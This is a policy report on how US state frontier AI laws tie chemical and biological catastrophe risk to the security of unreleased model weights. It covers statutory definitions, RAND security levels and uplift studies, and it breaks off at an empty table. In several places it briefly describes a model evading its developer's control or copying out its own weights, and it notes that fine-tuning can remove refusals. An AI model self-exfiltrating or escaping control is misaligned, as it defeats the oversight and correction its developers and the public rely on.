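# State Frontier AI Laws, Chemical and Biological Catastrophe, and the Security of Unreleased Model Weights

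## Why would a state link chemical and biological weapons to the security of AI model weights?

State frontier AI laws are American state statutes that regulate the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. According to *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026), by the policy-tracking firm MultiState, there are thousands of AI bills in state legislatures, but only a handful each session are of this kind. These laws deal with catastrophic harms, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons made with a model's help. They also require the largest developers to publish and follow a plan, called a frontier AI framework, which covers, among other things, how the company protects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of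 its unreleased models.

The California Legislature made the first attempt with *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have imposed safety and security duties on developers before they began training a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Exactly one year later, he signed a lighter bill, SB 53.

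New York's legislature had by then passed its own Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's law. The New York Law Journal (2025) described such bargains as her regular practice. The final version puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers" (Davis Polk, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers will run the same systems in those states and nationwide.

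| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 | California's legislature completes passage of SB 1047 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amendments to the RAISE Act |
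| 6 July 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois SB 315 |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act and the first Illinois provisions take effect |
| 1 January 2028 | The Illinois framework and audit duties begin |

In early December 2026, only SB 53 is in effect. The Illinois law takes effect in two stages (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The disclosure and whistleblower provisions come first, and the framework and independent audits follow a year later.

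### Weights, and who holds them

A large language model converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and turns the result back into text. During training, the developer runs the model over enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights, a little at a time, in whatever direction improves the output. California's lawmakers used nearly the same definition in SB 1047 and SB 53, where a model weight is a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces SB 53 in full.

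*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the nonprofit research organization RAND, gives the standard account of why the weights file matters so much, which is that it contains the result of everything expensive about making a model. RAND estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is a single graphics chip working for a year) and cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief who has the file needs only computers to run it on and the model's architecture, which is the layout of its calculation and which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. Those prices are from 2024 and both models are old now, but the file is still worth stealing because making a model costs so much more than running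 one.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers send text to the company's servers and receive replies, either through a website or by connecting their own software through an application programming interface (API). If a model is open-weight, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. Guarding any particular copy is then pointless, as RAND noted, which is why the state laws refer to *unreleased* weights.

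Even when a company doesn't release a model's weights, they may be in more than one place. RAND listed five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public API, and installations that a separate organization runs on its own premises. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected companies to move them back into data centers.

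### What the thief leaves behind

A company that serves a closed model can make it harder for someone to use the model to develop a weapon. Separate programs can filter out questions and answers that look dangerous. Staff and software can watch the logs for anyone who asks for a dangerous procedure in many innocent-looking pieces, and the company can close that person's account. These safeguards run on the company's machines and are not part of the weight file, so anyone who copies the file and runs it elsewhere gets the model without them. RAND judged that for someone with the weights, "abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible".

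A stolen model keeps one safeguard, its training to refuse dangerous requests, because the effects of that training are stored in the weights. But anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, a process called fine-tuning, which can weaken or remove the refusals. SB 1047's drafters had this in mind when they used the term "post-training modification," which covered both fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards against hazardous misuse. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, but the company can then inspect the training data and test the result, which it can't do with a stolen copy.

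A developer also cannot take back a model once its weights have leaked or been stolen. If a company discovers that its own product gives too much help with pathogens, it can quickly add a filter or withdraw the product, but neither step affects a leaked copy. SB 1047 would have made developers prepare for a "full shutdown," but only of the copies they controlled, and it is hard to see how any law could have demanded more. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

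### From theft to weapons

The argument that joins the weapons provisions to the security provisions has four steps:

1. A sufficiently capable model may help a person make a chemical or biological weapon that the person could not have made, or not as easily, without it. The usual word for this added ability is *uplift*.
2. The developer's safeguards limit how much of that help reaches the public.
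3. Theft of the weights removes the safeguards, for the thief and for everyone to whom the thief gives a copy.
4. So a developer that wants to keep its model out of weapons work has to guard the file as well as the conversation.

Lawmakers have mostly not stated the link explicitly. SB 1047 came closest. Its findings warned that AI might enable the creation and proliferation of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and it counted theft of weights as a safety incident when the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a "critical harm". The bill's first example of such a harm was a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties. SB 53 connects the two subjects less closely, with biological attacks in its findings and weight security seventh in a list of ten topics for the framework. In New York, the sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark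 AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists bioweapons among the severe risks and, in a neighboring paragraph, cybersecurity "to prevent model theft" among the things a developer must plan for. Sources outside the legislatures make the connection more directly. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* names novel pandemics as a possible result if malicious actors steal the weights of a sufficiently capable model. RAND's study came from its Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies.

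A government has reason to step in because developers' commercial incentive to protect their expensive model weights covers only their own losses. If a stolen model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the people who suffer will have had no dealings with the developer, and a security budget set to protect intellectual property won't be based on the harm to them. RAND similarly treated public safety as a motive separate from the commercial one, and it warned that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its employer. California's legislature also found in SB 53 that, although the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

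Strictly, that argument supports action by some government but does not favor California over the federal government. SB 1047's findings stated that California leads the world in AI and, a few lines later, claimed an "essential role" for the state.

A state also has a practical reason to single out weights, which are easier to protect than an AI company's other secrets. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, and most employees who use a model don't need to read the whole file. An engineer can simply remember the architecture. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make the same contrast between weights and research know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They point out that a person can pass on some of this know-how in a brief conversation, and that in some cases it could itself lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities.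 A law about weights doesn't stop a rival from learning the methods and training its own model, though this takes longer than stealing the weights.

### Five levels of security, by attacker

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class of attacker that a system should stop. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who launch untargeted attacks. At SL2 it can likely thwart most professional but opportunistic attempts, in which capable hackers spend moderate effort or have no particular target. SL3 is for cybercrime syndicates and insiders, a class in which RAND also put disgruntled employees, industrial spies and well-resourced terrorist organizations. SL4 is for most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups. The top nations can mount more than a hundred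 operations of this kind a year. SL5 is for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority, though RAND wrote more cautiously that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed more than thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software and cracked passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. They then assigned the defenses against each attack to the lowest level at which that attack became feasible. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND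 did not intend the levels as a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it did not specify which models need which level.

RAND's definitions have not changed since. A June 2024 revision added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and made one addition to an appendix. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit cross-industry task force, describes the top level in more detail and keeps RAND's meaning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues created a parallel scale for research know-how under a separate name, "insight security levels".

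### Would a thief use it, and would it help?

The four-step argument holds only if the uplift is real and whoever takes the weights would use them to make a weapon or pass them to someone who would.

The thieves able to steal model weights may not be the people most likely to use them for a mass-casualty weapon. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. If that is about right, the defenses would probably stop the terrorist groups most likely to want such a weapon, and the thieves who get through would mostly be governments. Thiergart and colleagues expect governments to want models that can automate AI research, for economic and geopolitical advantage. A government that wants a biological weapon can hire biologists, and one that has spent heavily on stealing a model would presumably rather keep the copy to itself.

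Still, a stolen copy can spread beyond whoever first took it. A government may guard its copy less well than the company guarded the original, or hand it to a proxy. Criminals sell what they take. An employee with a grievance can post the weights online, where anyone can download them, whatever the employee intended. Even then, a very large model will not run on a laptop, so users need to own or rent serious hardware, which excludes some people. Weights may also get out without a human thief. SB 1047 listed the "escape" of weights beside their theft, and Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat.

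Uplift is the help a stolen model gives beyond what a person could already get from textbooks, colleagues or models that anyone can download. If an open-weight model were just as useful to an attacker, stealing a closed one would not add to the danger, though it would still hurt the company. The premise that theft adds to the danger could therefore be true of only some models, and could stop being true of a given model once an equally useful open-weight model is released. California's lawmakers did not claim to have settled the question, finding in SB 53 only that "there is concern" that advanced systems "could have" capabilities that pose catastrophic risks.

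## What counts as a chemical or biological catastrophe under these laws?

The enacted laws define "catastrophic risk", the phrase in that finding, and the definition determines their scope. A frontier AI framework consists of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so it need not cover weapons dangers outside the definition. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act used a different term, "critical harm", with a different scope.

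| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Human toll | "Mass casualties", no number | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| Financial alternative, for weapons | None | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion, property only |
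| The model's part | Causes or materially enables the harm | Causes or materially enables the harm | Gives "expert-level assistance" |
| Exclusion for public information | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main trigger | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need over $500 million in revenue |

### Critical harm in the two earlier texts

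California's SB 1047 listed CBRN weapons first among four kinds of critical harm. The harm counted only if someone created or used such a weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties" and a covered model caused or materially enabled it. The definitions give no number for mass casualties, so a court would have had to set the threshold, presumably somewhere between two deaths and two hundred. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model commits with little supervision, could qualify through either mass casualties or $500 million in damage, but the weapons category had no damage alternative. An attack that left a city district uninhabitable and killed nobody could have qualified only under the fourth kind, a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity.

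This vagueness would have mattered because the bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company considering a release would have had to guess how large a harm had to be to count as critical.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the law that legislators first passed, defined critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". The harm had to result from either a CBRN weapon or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

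That version also had a rule for harm that another person inflicts, such as a thief who uses a stolen model to build a weapon. Such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities, and different design, security measures or safety protocols could have prevented or reduced it. For stolen weights, the last condition would have depended on whether better security could have stopped the thief. The replacement definition has no such rule.

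### The enacted definition, piece by piece

SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that what a developer does with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

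The New York State Senate (2026) bill that rewrote the RAISE Act has nearly the same definition, with the same exclusions, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine called the three states' laws "substantially harmonized".

The new term describes a risk, unlike the older one, which described a harm, so a catastrophic risk can exist even if nobody has been hurt or has tried to hurt anyone. None of the three texts defines "foreseeable" or "material". In the ordinary legal senses, a risk is foreseeable if a developer could reasonably anticipate it and material if it is more than trivial. These meanings leave much open to interpretation, and the developer interprets them first, since it writes the framework and sets the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous.

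In July 2025, the draft of SB 53 required more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, according to an analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By the September hearing, the number had dropped to 50, which widened the bill while most of the other changes narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), summarizes the threshold as "more than 50 deaths", which is stricter than the bill's text because the text counts serious injuries equally. The difference is large for a chemical attack, which can injure far more people than it kills.

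SB 53's financial threshold is narrower than it looks. It covers damage to or loss of property, tangible or intangible, and a separate section excludes any fall in the value of shares. The July draft used New York's broader wording, which referred to rights in money or property. A small outbreak that closed airports and emptied restaurants for a month might cost the economy many billions without damaging much property, and it isn't clear that those losses would count.

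"Expert-level assistance" has no definition either. It could mean help as good as an expert's or help that lets a beginner perform like an expert. The committee's September analysis is closer to the first reading, because it treats each listed behavior as something that once required expert knowledge. It contrasts a search engine, which might point someone to information about dangerous pathogens, with a model that could combine the information and guide the person through the work. The law's text also doesn't specify who receives the help, so a model that saves a trained microbiologist some months could qualify if the time saved contributed materially to the harm.

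Of the three listed behaviors, only the one involving weapons clearly covers a person who deliberately uses a model to do harm. The second applies only when nobody meaningfully supervises the model, and the third only when the model escapes human control. If a criminal gang steals a model and closely directs it in an attack on a power grid, the attack probably falls outside the definition, however much damage it does, but the definition can apply if the gang gets expert help from the model with a nerve agent. When people steal weights and use them themselves, the theft therefore becomes a catastrophic risk in law mainly through CBRN weapons.

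### Why the definition includes "storage"

The risk has to come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Storage is the odd item in that list, and none of the statutes explains it. It also appeared in both earlier texts. The first RAISE Act referred to a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model, and SB 1047 excluded harms unrelated to a developer's creation, storage, use or release of one.

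A model's weights exist as a file on the developer's servers well before any customer can use the model, and some models never go on sale. If someone steals a copy of the file and uses it to make a weapon, the developer has only stored the model, not deployed it. Because the list includes storage, the danger still counts, and the framework must address it.

A developer could object that the thief caused the deaths and that storing a file did not "materially contribute" to them. The enacted laws do not directly address this objection because they lack the intervening-actor rule from the first RAISE Act. But it is hard to see how stored weights could contribute to a mass-casualty event unless someone obtains them or the model gets itself out. If a thief's involvement always broke the chain of causation, the laws' reference to storage would cover almost nothing. No court has decided this question.

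### Information that is available elsewhere

All three enacted laws exclude risk from information a model outputs if it is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (the statutory term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The exclusion was a late addition to SB 53. Its reasoning comes from a working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning the danger that models add to the existing risk from older technologies such as search engines.

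How much this exclusion removes depends on the meaning of "substantially similar form". It plainly covers a model that repeats a textbook passage. But if a model combines facts scattered over forty papers, or diagnoses a failed experiment from a description, no public source contains that answer in a similar form, even though every underlying fact may be public. People who worry about uplift mostly have this second kind of help in mind, so on this reading the laws still cover the serious cases.

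SB 1047's version of this exclusion differed in two ways. Information would have counted as public only if an "ordinary person" could reasonably access it, so material that only a specialist could find would not have qualified. The bill also compared the model only with sources other than *covered* models, so a smaller model, below the bill's computing threshold, would have counted as a public source. If a free model of that size gave the same answer, the larger model's developer could have relied on the exclusion.

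The enacted laws rule out that defense. Their baseline is a world without foundation models of any size, including open-weight ones. The statutory test therefore differs from the practical question about uplift, because a closed model's output doesn't legally count as public information even when an open-weight model gives the same help. This choice seems deliberate, or at least sensible, since otherwise each release of a capable open-weight model would reduce every other developer's duties.

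The first RAISE Act had no public-information exclusion. New York acquired one when it adopted California's definition.

Two other exclusions matter less here. One is for lawful activity of the federal government, which would cover a national laboratory that uses a model in biodefense work. The other is for harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This could apply when someone uses a general chatbot alongside a specialized molecule-design program and the specialized program does the dangerous part.

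### Computing power and revenue trigger the duties

Computing power and revenue, not these definitions, determine which companies the laws cover. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million the year before. A large frontier developer must publish a framework even if its model is poor at biology, while a company below the computing threshold has no duties under these provisions even if its model is excellent at designing toxins.

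The September committee analysis cites an example of the second case, though only to show the danger of chemical weapons. In a 2022 experiment, researchers altered an AI drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and within six hours it had proposed 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. A drug-design system isn't built for general output, so it is not a foundation model, and SB 53 would not apply to it however much computing power went into it.

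Newsom made a similar complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. The law he signed a year later has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, which excludes more developers. Earlier texts tried to cover some smaller models. SB 1047 included certain models that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered one, at a lower computing threshold. The first RAISE Act included models that a developer trained on a frontier model's outputs, a method called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The enacted definitions have no separate distillation rule.

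There is still a decent argument for using computing power as the threshold. A company can work out before training begins whether it will cross 10^26 operations, and an outsider can make a reasonable estimate. Nobody can test a model for dangerous knowledge before it exists, and a law that applied only to models already known to be dangerous would give developers a reason not to test them. But the threshold can become outdated. The committee noted that as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them.

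The July draft of SB 53 defined "dangerous capability" separately, but the legislature later merged it into the definition of catastrophic risk. Under the final text, a large developer sets its own thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, and must describe them in its framework.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a second, slightly wider definition that replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". An employee who handles safety incidents at a frontier developer can therefore also report a catastrophic danger from one of the company's smaller models.

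### Two past attacks against the thresholds

No AI model was involved in the 2001 anthrax letters or the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, so neither could meet the full definition. But they give a sense of how large an event must be to meet the numerical thresholds.

The anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. That total of 22 is well below the threshold of 50, and further below the 100 in the first RAISE Act. It is unclear whether it would have counted as "mass casualties" under SB 1047. One later estimate put the cost of decontamination at a little over $300 million, while the FBI put total damage at more than $1 billion. The attack also fails the financial test on the lower figure, and might pass on the higher one, but only if nearly all of that total counts as damage to property.

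Timing also matters, because the enacted laws require a "single incident" and the sender posted the letters in two batches, about three weeks apart and to different addresses. California's July draft had read "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have let a lawyer easily add the two mailings together. Under the final wording, the most serious biological attack in recent American history might count as two incidents, each too small to qualify.

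The Tokyo attack gives a different result. Members of the Aum Shinrikyo sect released sarin on several trains during one morning rush hour, which most people would call a single incident. At least 13 people died. More than 5,000 went to hospitals, most of them with mild symptoms or none. Doctors classed roughly 50 as severely or critically ill and nearly 1,000 more as moderately ill. The statutes don't define how severe an injury must be to count as serious. If only the dead and the gravest cases count, the total is close to the 50-person threshold. If even a small part of the moderate group also counts, the total easily exceeds both that threshold and New York's old threshold of 100. The attack would fall far short of the threshold under the committee's shorthand of 50 deaths.

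The threshold is high, since the best-known chemical terrorist attack meets it but the best-known American biological attack probably does not. The laws still reach further than that comparison suggests, because they cover what could foreseeably happen, and a capability that once produced a small attack might have produced a much larger one. Both attacks involved people with scientific training. The FBI concluded that a government anthrax researcher had sent the letters, and Aum Shinrikyo had its own chemists. The phrase "expert-level assistance" reflects the fear that a model might stand in for such people.

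### Do current models meet the definition?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on that fear. The researchers brought 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use ordinary internet sources, and 77 to use those sources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

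This design fits the statutory question unusually well. The internet group had search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube but no language models, which is almost exactly the baseline in the public-information exclusion. Any difference between the groups is help that people could get only from a foundation model.

The trial found no sign that models helped people complete the three core tasks, which was its main measure. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). But with only nine successes in total, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to about 2.6 times that rate.

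Other results lean modestly toward uplift. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the model group completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

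Both groups of participants rated YouTube as their most useful resource. By the end, the people with models considered them less helpful than they had in the second week. The models often gave wrong answers in the task that required analyzing genetic sequences.

The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 a chatbot did not turn a typical beginner into a competent virologist in eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about whether the risk is material under these laws, because a determined group would have more time and might include someone with training, and a risk can be material even if most people who try will fail. The models in the trial are also well over a year old.

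Tests on a computer are cheaper to run and easier to repeat with new models, but they cover less of the work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answer written and multiple-choice biology questions over two months. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did long coding tasks and "agentic" (multi-step) ones, typically one each. Even a large gain on such tasks would show only that models help with knowledge and planning. Hong and colleagues ran their trial because strong scores on tasks like these might not carry over to laboratory work, and they mostly did not.

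The public evidence is thinner for chemical weapons. The committee's only example was the drug-design experiment, which produced a list of molecules and did not test whether anyone could make them.

The developers' classifications suggest more danger than the trial does. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model at the company's CB-1 threshold, which covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not at CB-2, which covers novel ones. OpenAI first classed a model as "High" in biology in July 2025. It called this a precaution and acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

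These ratings are compatible with the trial. Hong and colleagues counted beginners who finished the work, whereas a company deciding on a threshold asks whether a model might significantly help somebody, and may act before it has proof. "Foreseeable and material risk" is closer to the company's question. After publishing a finding that its model reached such a threshold, a developer would have trouble arguing that the danger was unforeseeable.

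Whether the risk is also material depends on which copy of the model is being assessed. Filters and monitoring may greatly reduce the risk from the version on sale, and a developer could reasonably conclude that deployment poses no catastrophic risk. The risk from the stored weights depends on what the model can do without those filters, which is how Hong's participants used the 2025 models, and on how likely someone is to steal the file.

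## What did California's vetoed SB 1047 require for weight security?

SB 1047 would have set a legal minimum for developers' defenses against weight theft. Section 22603(a) of the final text that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), listed what a developer had to do before starting to train a covered model. The first requirement was to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe post-training modification. Those protections had to be appropriate in light of the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

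American health-privacy and banking rules also call for administrative, technical and physical protections. For model weights, these would include measures such as staff vetting and limits on who may read the file, encryption and monitoring, and locks and guards at the data center. Developers would have had to guard against copying of the weights, and also against intruders using the model in place and employees secretly training it to stop refusing requests.

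The clause applied to the covered model and every "covered model derivative" that the developer controlled, but it did not mention weights. The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy on a backup server or a researcher's laptop would have needed protection as much as the original.

### How a court would have judged the defenses

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide sympathetic to the bill, describes it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation, and adds that tort law already requires it of everyone. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), cites the section of California's Civil Code that makes people liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care in managing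 their property. So even without SB 1047, someone hurt by a weapon that a thief built with a stolen model could have tried to sue the developer, but would have had to persuade a court that the developer had a duty to protect strangers from the thief. The bill would have put that duty in statute, so the state would not have had to make the same argument.

Under a reasonableness standard, a successful theft does not by itself prove a violation. Courts ask whether the missing precaution was worth taking. The best-known way of putting this is Judge Learned Hand's formula from 1947, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden B is less than the probability of the harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

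B < P × L

Suppose a company declined to spend $20 million on a defense that would have cut the chance of theft by one percentage point. Leaving aside the company's own losses, the omission is negligent if a theft would do more than $2 billion of harm on average ($20 million divided by 0.01). If only one theft in a hundred led to an attack, the attack would have to do more than $200 billion of harm for the omission to be negligent. Nobody has good figures for either probability, and opposing experts would probably disagree about them by a factor of ten or more.

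The bill required courts judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care to consider the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The security clause required reasonable protections rather than reasonable care, but a court would probably have used the same factors. The developer also had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The bill did not require any particular method, so companies could choose their own defenses but could not know for certain whether they had done enough.

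Under the bill, comparison with other developers was one of several factors that were "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Courts have long treated industry custom the same way. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may lag behind what reasonable care requires.

The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, able to combine cyber, physical and deceptive methods. This describes a foreign intelligence service, though it would also fit a very capable criminal group. The grammar of the clause mentioning these threats better supports requiring a developer to count them among the risks and do what is reasonable about them than requiring defenses that actually stop them. On RAND's scale, defending against the standard operations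 of state-sponsored groups calls for SL4. If frontier companies were at roughly SL3, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimated, a developer could have matched its competitors and still fallen short of what the clause required. A court seems much less likely to have demanded SL5, which some of RAND's experts doubted that anyone could achieve.

### Why the duty began before training

Weights exist from the first step of training, when they are close to random, and they become more valuable as the run goes on. Developers save copies along the way so that a hardware failure doesn't erase months of work. A copy from late in the run may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. A security duty that began at release would not cover these copies or the finished model during the months of testing, and it would never apply to a model that the company kept for its own use.

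Starting early is also more practical, because building a secure data center is easier than securing one that already has a training run under way and hundreds of people with access. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (June 2024), estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the computing power that would make a model "covered", so companies would have known that the duty was coming before they trained the first model subject to it.

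The drawback is that "appropriate in light of the risks" requires a forecast, because there is no model to test yet. A cautious developer would have had to protect the weights as though the model might help with nerve agents, while a less cautious one could have argued that it had no reason to expect this. The bill partly addressed this problem by requiring developers to re-evaluate all protections annually, so a developer whose tests later revealed dangerous knowledge could not keep relying on its original forecast. A year is a long time in this industry, but the general duty of reasonable protection would presumably have required a faster response to an alarming test result.

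### The provisions around the duty

The bill also required the developer to write and implement a *safety and security protocol* before training. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would meet all its obligations under the act, including the security duty. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the developer was following it, and named senior staff had to ensure that the developer did. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full one on request. Redaction matters for security plans because a detailed public account of the defenses could help someone steal the weights. The bill allowed redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and California's public records law would not have applied to what the Attorney General received.

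The full shutdown capability would have covered only the training run and the copies that the developer controlled, and it would have had a narrow use in a security emergency. A company that found an intruder in its systems could have stopped the model before the intruder did more with it, but would first have had to consider whether critical infrastructure depended on the model.

The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have applied at a later stage, and would also have covered any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company could still have lawfully kept a model too dangerous to release on its servers, and the more dangerous the model was, the more the public's safety would have depended on the security clause alone.

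From 1 January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted material, assessed the company's compliance and internal controls, and listed any failures in a report, again with a redacted version for the public and a full one for the Attorney General on request. Employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, could have reported violations to the state without fear of retaliation, so an engineer who knew that too many people could download the weights could have reported it before the next audit.

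The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could sue over any violation. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. But the penalties applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

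Because the bill mentioned theft and weights are presumably property, on a literal reading a careless developer could have owed a penalty as soon as someone stole its weights, before anyone misused the copy. The developer would have replied that the legislature meant other people's property, and the wording leaves room for both views. Injunctions had no such condition, so if an audit revealed poor security, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order repairs before any theft. This was probably the most useful power in the bill, because nobody can reverse the theft of weights afterwards.

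SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records of the customer's payments and internet addresses, and be able to shut down the machines on which that customer trained or ran models. This rule might have affected a thief who wanted to retrain a stolen model on a large scale, but it would not have affected one who only wanted to ask the model questions, since that takes far less computing power.

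### From the February draft to the final text

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a legislative tracking page, lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between 7 February and 3 September 2024. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to prevent "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, or inadvertent release or escape of the model weights". Its security clause did not include the word "reasonable".

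| | February 2024 draft | Assembly committee's version, June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
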